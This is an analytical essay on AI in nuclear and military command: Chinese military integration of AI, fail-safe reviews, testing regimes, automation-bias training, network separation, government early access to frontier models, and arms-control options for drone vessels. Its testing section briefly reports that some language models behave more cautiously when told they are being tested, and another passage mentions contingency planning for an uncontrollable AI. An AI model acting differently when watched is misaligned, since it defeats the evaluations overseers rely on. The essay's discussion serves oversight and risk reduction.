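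China has taken a different route to what its military calls "intelligentization", the spread of AI throughout its forces. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to that goal. Ruzic describes a system in which the state moves commercial AI into military use through established channels and sets common technical standards for commercial and military AI. This could avoid the American problem of joining many separate programmes after the services have bought them.

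How well the Chinese system works is much less certain. Ruzic acknowledges that he relies on inference because China's military institutions are opaque. In March 2026 a group of uncrewed L30 boats carried out coordinated patrols and interceptions off Zhuhai. This shows technical skill, but organisers can arrange an exercise so that the communications work and the opponent behaves as expected. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have not had the weekly feedback from combat that Russian and Ukrainian engineers receive.

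Some Chinese writers see Western caution as an opportunity. In the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, Wang Ronghui developed a theory of "dissipative warfare", which aims to create disorder faster than an opponent can deal with it. Ruzic reads this as a plan to exploit the delays that human review causes. If he is right, American commanders will feel pressure to cut review, even though human review caught the false report about the Chinese ship in time.

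By late 2027 there should be better evidence on both efforts than organisation charts and published theories. Useful measures for the American command would include how long it takes to get a working fix into the field after a fault is reported, and the share of drones that still do their job under unexpected jamming. China is unlikely to publish either figure, but foreign navies can watch what its boats do when an exercise goes wrong.

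## What governments can do on their own

Governments used to rely heavily on treaties to manage nuclear danger, but few of those treaties are left. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended the same year without agreeing on a final document. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), nuclear-armed states are responding to the growing risks by investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. But a government can still make its own forces safer and harder to destroy without a rival's consent.

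A government planning its forces has to guess how good AI will be while they are in service. In March 2025, about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives met in Ottawa to discuss that question. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five paths AI might take by 2030: progress could stall, level off, continue quickly, accelerate as AI automates AI research, or become exponential. They want governments to prepare for the whole range.

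A defence ministry can decide what to buy by asking whether each measure would still be worth its cost if AI improved much more slowly, or much faster, than the ministry expects. A list of possible futures is not enough to make that decision.

### Reviewing nuclear safeguards

In a nuclear fail-safe review, independent experts with access to classified information look for ways that an accident, a false warning or an unauthorized order could lead to nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, campaigns for such reviews. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists safeguards such as coded locks, physical switches that prevent detonation, and a rule that no one can launch a weapon alone.

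The American precedent began with Senator Sam Nunn, who told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that he also wanted President Bush to challenge the Soviets to review their own safeguards. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led a committee that worked from 1990 to 1992. The committee heard outside experts, used red teams to challenge its work, and took account of dissenting views, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

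One question was whether to put coded locks on submarine missiles, which crews could fire without a code throughout the Cold War. The Navy finished adding the locks in 1996 or 1997. Another question was whether to fit missiles with devices that could destroy them after launch. A government could then stop a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy who learned the code could also stop one launched on purpose. Little is publicly known about what the committee recommended on this point.

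Congress ordered a second review in 2022. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* explains that this review covered the weapons, the command system and the systems that warn of an attack. The review ended in 2024, and Congress has received a briefing. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, noted that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about carrying out the findings. She also pointed to France, which openly describes how it separates responsibility for securing its weapons from responsibility for carrying out orders. A government can evidently explain some of its safeguards without giving away secrets.

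In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a new generation of reviews designed for AI. It argued that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. Reviewers would therefore need to trace information as well as inspect equipment. For example, they could take one sentence from a president's briefing, find every AI system that had handled it, and ask what would have happened if each had been wrong.

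A review costs very little compared with a nuclear arsenal. Even if AI stopped improving, a review could find ordinary faults like the bad computer chip that caused the false alarms of 1980. If AI improves quickly, one review every 30 years is far too few, and a permanent body that could reopen its review after a major software change would be more useful.

### Testing before use and after every update

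A military can test an AI system in stages. Engineers first run it on records that were not used to train it, and a second team tries to fool it. Officers then use it in exercises, because a person and a machine may fail together in ways that neither would alone. A few units receive it before everyone else and report its failures. Testers have to repeat at least some of these stages after an update, since fixing one fault can introduce another.

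To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a serious error in at most one case in 1,000, testers need to run about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A computer that replays a case every minute can finish in 50 hours. Officers working through each case in a half-hour exercise would need 1,500 hours, or 18,000 hours a year if the software changed every month. It therefore makes sense to run the automatic tests after every update, and to repeat the full exercises only when an update changes what officers see or how the system classifies targets.

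The tests are worth the time and money they take. If one update in 20 contains a serious fault, the chance that at least one faulty version reaches the force during two years of monthly updates is 71 per cent without testing. Tests that catch four faults out of five reduce that chance to 21 per cent.

Tests of language models should give them enough computing power to reason at length. Pruet and colleagues note that a model can then do many tasks that it fails with less, so testers who allow too little could miss both useful and dangerous abilities. The tests should also look like ordinary work, since some models answer more cautiously when told they are being tested.

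The main drawback of testing is the time it takes. If AI improves slowly, each version stays in service long enough to justify the effort. If it improves quickly, testers may fall behind, and the safest response is to skip some versions rather than deploy them untested. The United States also has a reason to act now because, as Agahi points out, it is already modernising its nuclear command systems. Writing test requirements into the modernisation contracts will be easier than adding them later.

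### Training people to question the machine

The experiments on automation bias suggest that knowing about AI helps people use it sensibly, but they don't show which kind of training works best. Planted errors can be used to train officers' trust in a system as well as to measure it. Airports already use this method. Their software inserts images of weapons into scans of real luggage, which gives screeners who may never see a real bomb regular practice at finding one.

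If one in 1,000 AI reports is wrong, an officer who reads 20 a shift will encounter an error about once every 50 shifts. If trainers plant errors in one report out of 40, the officer will encounter one about every two shifts.

Unlike airports, nuclear forces have to run drills with planted errors on separate equipment, because training data in the live warning system caused the false alarm of November 1979. Trainers can still hide which reports are wrong and include some shifts with no errors.

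Training also fails if officers expect to be punished for applying it. A general who publicly scolds a captain for delaying a report that turned out to be correct can undo months of practice. Senior commanders should therefore do the same drills and see how often they accept the planted errors themselves.

Letting officers object to AI reports they doubt is one of the cheapest measures, and it is useful with the software militaries already have. It becomes harder as AI improves, because a larger share of the objections will be mistaken. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 reports and officers doubt one correct report in 100, they will raise about 100 needless objections for every real error. An objection should therefore trigger a quick second check, such as a call to the sensor site, rather than automatically block the report.

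### Keeping nuclear and conventional networks apart

Separate networks for nuclear and conventional forces make it less likely that an attack on conventional forces will also cut nuclear communications. But new satellites and radio links are expensive, and if a network carries only nuclear orders, an enemy knows exactly what to attack.

A country might be able to send nuclear orders over five links that it shares with its conventional forces. If each link has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a war, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one survives. Two dedicated links would do better in a conventional war if the enemy tried to spare them. If each had a 90 per cent chance of surviving, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one did. But if the enemy deliberately attacked them and their chances also fell to 30 per cent, that figure would drop to 51 per cent. With all seven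 links available, it would be 92 per cent. The best arrangement is therefore to use the dedicated links normally and keep the shared ones in reserve.

Separating software costs less. A ministry can choose not to run the same AI program on both networks, so that a single fault or intruder is less likely to affect both.

People can still carry AI's mistakes from one network to the other. For example, a false report from a conventional intelligence system can reach a president by telephone. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, even if it has no authority over nuclear weapons. Analysts could at least mark every AI-generated claim that nobody has checked against the original evidence, but not everything AI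 has touched, because readers would soon stop noticing the marks.

Dedicated links are worth having even if AI progress stalls, because an ordinary missile can destroy a shared link. How many to buy depends on the country, and the case is strongest for a country that expects a conventional war with a nuclear rival.

### Seeing change coming

Mitre asked American senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent. Officials who first learned of it from a press release would have little time to repair vulnerable networks. Mitre wants officials to understand the current technology, let military operators experiment with it on adequate computers, and plan for contingencies such as a Chinese breakthrough or an AI system that nobody can control.

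Arrangements made in 2026 give the US government some early access to advanced AI models. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

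By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge what officials test for, what result would delay a release, or whether military planners learn the results. Because access is tied to a release, officials may also get no warning of a model that a company uses only internally, and they get none of a Chinese model. Thirty days may be enough to fix some software flaws, but not to change a weapons programme.

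Access is of little use without people who can interpret what they find. NTI says frontier model developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first members of a programme meant to narrow that gap. Such programmes are cheap, but a ministry also needs permanent staff who can run tests themselves. One expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Officials who have watched a model do part of their job may take a forecast about the next model more seriously.

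Two indicators proposed by Pruet and colleagues could add to this warning. National Inference Compute measures a country's AI output, and Compute Mobilization Latency measures the time a government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency.

A long delay in redirecting computers can cancel out a lead in AI output. In a ten-day crisis, a country that can produce 100 units of AI output a day but needs eight days to redirect its computers would get 200 units of useful output. A rival that can produce only 30 units a day but needs one day to redirect its computers would get 270.

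Both numbers would be hard to estimate for a secretive rival. Better algorithms can also raise a country's output without any new chips. The measures would work best alongside evidence closer to the weapons, such as how long a rival takes to turn a laboratory result into a sea trial. They are also more useful if a ministry decides in advance what it will do when an indicator passes a certain level, because otherwise officials can always ask for another year of data.

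### Ordering submarines under uncertainty

Dispersal, decoys and new launchers cost far more than the other measures, and because the equipment lasts for decades, a wrong guess is expensive. In a hypothetical example, a navy plans to order 12 missile submarines, one a year. Each takes seven years to build and serves for 40. The navy measures their safety margin as the number of decibels by which a rival's sensors must improve to hear a submarine at a dangerous distance. The design starts with a margin of 20 decibels.

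If sensors improve by 0.2 decibels a year, the last submarine retires in year 58 with more than 8 decibels of margin left. If they improve by 2 decibels a year, the margin disappears in year 10, so the first submarine has only three safe years at sea and the last nine have none.

Shorter renewal cycles help in the cases between these two. A refit that made a submarine 6 decibels quieter would make up for 30 years of lost margin in the slow case but only three years in the fast one. A navy that had to refit its submarines every three years would struggle to keep enough of them at sea.

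The navy could order all 12 under one contract, or order six and decide on the rest in year 6. Let the second choice cost 10 per cent more for each submarine, partly because the design leaves spare space and power for future equipment. In the slow case the navy eventually buys all 12 and pays an extra 1.2 times the price of one submarine. In the fast case it stops at six, pays for the equivalent of 6.6 and saves 5.4. If *q* is the probability of the fast case, flexibility is worth buying when

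5.4*q* > 1.2(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.18.

By year 6 the sensors would have gained 12 decibels in the fast case and 1.2 in the slow one. The navy could detect that difference by regularly hunting its own submarines with the best sensors available, although a rival might have better ones.

| Purchase | If detection improves slowly | If detection improves fast | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six submarines with spare space and power | They stay hidden for decades | They stay hidden briefly but are easier to adapt | Both cases |
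| Regular trials against the navy's own submarines | They show that the margin is holding | They give warning before the second order | Both cases |
| Backup communications and stronger encryption | Orders are more likely to get through | The same | Both cases |
| A few decoys that imitate submarine noise | They add some protection | The navy can quickly build more | Both cases |
| All 12 submarines under one contract | This is the cheapest way to buy them | Nine enter service too late to hide | Slow case only |
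| A large new force of mobile land missiles | It adds cost and is harder to control | It can retaliate if the submarines can't hide | Fast case only |

Governments have reason to strengthen the encryption of nuclear communications before anyone knows how quickly AI will advance mathematics. The response to quantum computing is a useful precedent. In 1994 a mathematician published a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used codes, long before anyone could build a suitable machine. American officials began looking for replacements about two decades later, partly because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists.

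A government could design and test a few launchers for the land missiles now, then build the rest only if the submarine trials go badly.

The evidence so far fits the slow case better, since Sanchez found only incremental improvement in submarine detection. A navy that puts the chance of the fast case at 5 per cent would save money by ordering all 12 submarines at once. But this calculation leaves out the harm of losing a secure second strike. If that would be far worse than overpaying for submarines, and flexibility would leave money for another deterrent in time, a much smaller chance of the fast case would justify flexibility.

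### Does caution give away an advantage?

Many of these measures slow a military down, and some officials see delay as the greater danger. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that with AI-driven science "the most important thing is to get there first". A military that adopts AI early also starts learning from its mistakes sooner. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list military decline from slow AI adoption among the risks governments face.

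The usual reply is that an unreliable system is itself a military weakness. In 2003, for example, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft. A rival who discovers a predictable fault can also wait until a war to exploit it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that reliable AI may spread faster because people trust it, whereas a serious failure can turn them against a whole technology, as the Three Mile Island accident did with American nuclear power.

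The danger the reply describes is real, but it doesn't always justify waiting. If fielding a system a year early risks an accident that would ground it for two years, early use still gives more service on average as long as the chance of that accident is below one half. That gamble is reasonable for maintenance software, where people can correct most mistakes, but terrible for nuclear warning, where, as Shanahan put it, "there may not be a second chance." Governments can therefore move quickly in some parts of their armed forces and slowly in others.

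Analysts also disagree about which future deserves attention first. Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, including AI far beyond human ability. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British government, found deep uncertainty about AI's effects and recommended initial priorities that officials would revise as evidence improved. Much of the argument is now over whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten. Pruet and colleagues think the exact date matters less than it seems, because both are short compared with the time security institutions need to change.

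That favours starting the cheap measures immediately, but which expensive measure is most urgent depends on the country. The United States already has submarines that are hard to find, so it would probably gain more from checking how AI-generated claims reach the president. A country with a few launchers at known bases would gain more from hiding them, because its leaders have the strongest reason to rely on a hasty warning or an automated launch.

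## What rivals can agree on

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so much of the checking had ended well before the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to preserving the treaty. Three months after New START expired, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed, although its chair had cut the draft down to the NPT's most basic principles.

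A successor to New START would be hard to design now that China matters as well. Two countries can each accept equality with the other, but if three countries each insist on as many warheads as both rivals combined, no numbers above zero will satisfy them all. If A, B and C are the three warhead counts, and A must be at least B + C while B must be at least A + C, then C can't be more than zero.

### Why counting suits missiles better than software

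Suppose a country has 100 missile bases and hides illegal missiles at ten of them. Inspectors who choose 18 bases at random have about an 88 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. Moving the missiles before the inspectors arrive would take trucks and cranes, which satellites can photograph.

Now suppose the treaty bans a program that lets drones choose their own targets. The country can delete the program before an inspection and copy it back onto every drone afterwards, so the inspectors could visit all 100 bases and find nothing.

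Such a treaty would also have to cover thousands of ordinary companies, because civilian and military uses of AI overlap. For example, the software that steers a cargo ship around other traffic can also steer an armed vessel.

Inspections can also expose secrets. An inspector who counts the covered warheads on a missile learns little more than their number. But to confirm that a drone can't attack without approval, an inspector would have to read its code, which might also show how the drone recognises ships and how to fool it. A government may reasonably decide that such an inspection is more dangerous than the cheating it would prevent.

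### Limits on capability and rules on use

An agreement can limit capability (what a country may own or build), as New START did, or use (what it may do with what it has). For AI, rules on use are usually easier to verify, because other countries can see how a drone behaves even if they can't see its code, as CNAS pointed out in 2021. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) sorted the features of uncrewed ships and aircraft into those a rival could check and those it probably couldn't. The table applies that approach to several possible rules.

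| Possible rule | Type | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on computing power | Capability | The size of large data centres | Which programs they run |
| No software that lets drones choose targets | Capability | Very little | Whether a person or a program is in control |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vessels | Capability | Some visible weapons | Whether a warhead is nuclear |
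| No armed drones in an agreed zone | Use | The position of drones it can detect, and some of their weapons | Small or submerged drones |
| A minimum distance from crewed ships | Use | Position, speed and course | How the drone would react to an attack |
| Agreed lights and radio broadcasts | Use | Whether they match what other sensors show | Who really operates the drone |

A rule on use leaves the country with the weapon, so it can break the rule within minutes. Such rules therefore work best for preventing accidents that both governments want to avoid. Most are confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and codes of conduct, which lower the risk of accidental or mistaken war.

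### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often harassed one another at sea by flying low over ships, deliberately bumping vessels and making threatening manoeuvres. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after making several close passes near the American carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how such incidents led the two governments to sign an agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

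The agreement did not limit what either navy could build. It required ships to keep clear of one another, stay out of the other side's formations and use recognised signals. Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance. Crews could no longer simulate attacks, shine lights at a passing ship's bridge or perform aerobatics over its deck. According to FAS, each side also normally had to give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, and reported incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. A protocol signed in 1973 also banned mock attacks on civilian ships.

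Officers from both navies met every year to go through the complaints. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes the hardest test of these meetings. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations.

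The Americans went, though they skipped the lavish dinners. Their hosts kept pointing out that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

The meetings changed how both sides behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". He also said the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. The two navies were still meeting in 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to EU Reporter's *INCSEA prevention of incidents on and over the high seas* (2017). Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow.

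Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The drop is too large to be chance, but relations were improving anyway, and the two governments signed their first limits on nuclear missiles the day after the naval agreement. Later evidence makes it more likely that the rules themselves helped. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, without a serious incident between them. In 1985, when relations had been poor for years, Lehman said that incidents were still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

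The rules didn't stop all harassment. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the Black Sea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz concludes that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". A large fall in incidents could have had this mild effect, because few incidents would have led to war. If one incident in 10,000 led to war, the fall from 100 to 40 incidents a year would cut the risk over ten years from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If only one in a million did, the risk would fall from 0.1 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

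China and the United States signed a looser version in 1998, though dangerous encounters continued. The agreement borrowed many of the 1972 provisions, including the yearly meetings, but left out the special signals that the Americans and Soviets had developed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

Pedrozo argued in 2012 against a full Chinese version of the 1972 agreement, partly because China's navy was too weak to treat as an equal. That argument is out of date, since China's navy now has more ships than America's. His point that rules for navies would not apply to civilian vessels has held up better. In 2009 three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and the cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing. Rules that bind only navies might also not apply to a drone run by a private contractor.

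### A collision with a drone vessel

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in the 2021 CNAS paper, and Horowitz returned to the idea in 2026. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces. Militaries would share information about deployments in disputed areas and have a way to consult one another, perhaps including a hotline.

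The proposal also draws on prize law, which began in the 12th century and set out which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime. Captains then could not contact their governments for long periods, much like a drone that has lost its radio link.

The idea has had little study. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore whether it is feasible. After one workshop, a participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for such systems than in all the years before.

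Suppose an uncrewed American vessel in the South China Sea loses its radio link at night, develops a steering fault and heads towards a Chinese frigate. The frigate's captain sees an unlit boat approaching fast. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with drone boats that explode on contact, so the captain has good reason to fire. If the two are closing at 30 knots and the boat is one nautical mile away, the captain has two minutes to decide.

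Under an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, the US Navy could have announced several days earlier that uncrewed vessels would be in the area. When the link failed, the boat would send the loss-of-control signal that the 2024 CNAS study recommends, much as crewed ships that can't manoeuvre properly show two red lights, one above the other. If the frigate picked up a radio version of the signal ten miles away, its captain would have 20 minutes to turn aside. The crew would also avoid jamming or dazzling the boat's sensors, because that might disable whatever collision avoidance still worked.

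If the boat hit the frigate anyway and injured three sailors, officers on both sides would use the hotline. The Americans would say when the link had failed, and the Chinese could check whether the signal had come on then and whether the boat's course fitted the explanation. China would still be angry, but at the next yearly meeting it could ask for a rule that a vessel must stop if it loses contact near a warship. The following year, both sides could discuss whether American vessels had obeyed it.

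The signal helps only if attackers seldom fake it. Suppose the captain thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an approaching boat is attacking, and that 90 per cent of boats with real faults show the signal. If 10 per cent of attackers also show it, seeing the signal lowers the chance of attack to about 3 per cent. If half of attackers show it, the chance falls only to about 12 per cent, and if 90 per cent do, it stays at 20 per cent.

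A government that faked the signal once would therefore make it useless for its own faulty vessels too. This gives both sides some reason to be honest in peacetime, but much less on the first day of a war. Horowitz also expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

The Americans might also be reluctant to explain why the steering failed, because the explanation could show China how to cause the same fault or build better drones. They could share the track and the time of the failure without sharing the boat's code. That would probably be enough to calm a crisis but might not prevent another collision.

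The boat's legal status would also be in dispute. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, so China might claim the right to seize a vessel without one. CGSR (2025), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warns that such legal gaps make it hard to anticipate how incidents with uncrewed vessels will escalate.

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the fighter's manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Extending the old rules to uncrewed craft would close that gap, but it wouldn't stop a pilot whose government wanted the drone gone.

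### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement "a valuable first step" and describe the wider progress among nuclear powers as modest. Horowitz names only four states that have said they won't integrate AI into key nuclear decisions: China, France, Britain and the United States. Jensen and colleagues count seven that have made some promise of human control. The counts differ partly because governments have promised different things.

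The wording leaves a great deal open. Suppose an AI system reports an attack with 99 per cent confidence, ranks three responses and starts a countdown, and a president approves the first response after 40 seconds. The government could truthfully say that a human made the decision. Promises about the decision to use nuclear weapons also don't cover whether AI may raise the alert level or leave reports out of a briefing. They don't specify which human must decide either, so an officer in a bunker might count.

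Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association complains that the principle has no agreed definitions, no detailed rules and no way to hold anyone to account. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Their designers would face the always/never dilemma again.

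No outsider can verify a promise of human control, but that may not matter much. CNAS argued in 2021 that a rival's cheating would do a country little harm, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge. The United States, for example, can want humans to make its decisions without proof that China is doing the same.

A promise that requires no sacrifice may not change what a state does. The states with the strongest incentives to automate a launch are the least likely to sign. A promise can still help cautious officials, who can cite it against proposals for risky systems.

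### Declarations and the Geneva talks

The United States published a nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and about 60 countries have endorsed it. It calls for governments to test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off systems that behave in unexpected ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision left that out. Russia and China had not joined, according to The Watch's *Nations working to create rules for use of AI, autonomous weapons*, so the declaration did little for the relationships in which an accident would be most dangerous.

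In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate, non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems, which urged states to keep humans in control. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had already promised human control in its own policy. A state can evidently support the principle without supporting the UN as the place to develop it.

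Talks on autonomous weapons made somewhat more progress in November 2026. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it would be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some governments objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead.

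The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Even if each of 128 countries had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 per cent. The actual objections were easier to predict than random ones. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) says the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

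The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't ordered immediate negotiations on binding rules. A treaty without the main military powers could still discourage exports and influence those powers' allies, but it wouldn't govern an encounter between American and Chinese drones. A ban on a whole class of weapon would also still be hard to verify. CNAS notes that an autonomous weapon can look the same as a remotely piloted one, and that some weapons already in service, such as Israel's Harpy, may meet some countries' definitions of an autonomous weapon. Rules about where such weapons may operate and what they may attack would be easier to check.

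### Is AI an easier subject than nuclear weapons?

Perry World House started a project in November 2026 based on the idea that governments may find it easier to agree on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear issues. Concern about AI has already led to some cooperation outside traditional arms control. China may also be more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons, because it is a leader in AI alongside the United States but still has a much smaller nuclear arsenal.

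Critics object that AI changes too quickly for agreements to last, and that private companies control much of it. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt AI slowly, and that this is the pace that matters. It adds that commercial standards and testing methods are partly public, so they are easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programmes.

The reply about speed is convincing for nuclear command systems, which governments take years to replace. It is weaker for drones, whose software can change within weeks, as it has in Ukraine. An agreement about drones would last longer if it set a minimum distance from other ships and did not regulate software.

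China's attitude to verification is a bigger obstacle. CNAS reports that Chinese experts tend to think inspections favour the stronger side, and that China wants trust before verification, while Western governments hope verification will create trust. China has also treated military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour and cut them off when relations were bad, which is when they are most useful. The Soviet Navy, by contrast, kept meeting the Americans after the invasion of Afghanistan.

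China has shown some signs of interest. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's military, called for measures on military AI between the two countries and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. China's leaders also say they want to keep crises under control. Evidence of Russian interest is harder to find, and Russia opposed binding rules in Geneva.

A country that signs an agreement may still break it. China and India had agreed to limit their forces and the use of firearms along their disputed border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020. They fought mostly with fists and clubs, which probably kept deaths down. A government that feels cheated may also use a violation to justify escalating.

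The United States could easily test China's interest by proposing rules for uncrewed vessels in the maritime talks set up in 1998. It could also adopt some of the rules without waiting for an answer. Experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies would benefit from following new safety rules for drones even if China refused to join or cheated, Breaking Defense reported. An uncrewed American boat that shows its lights and broadcasts its position is less likely to hit a Chinese frigate, whether or not Chinese boats do the same.
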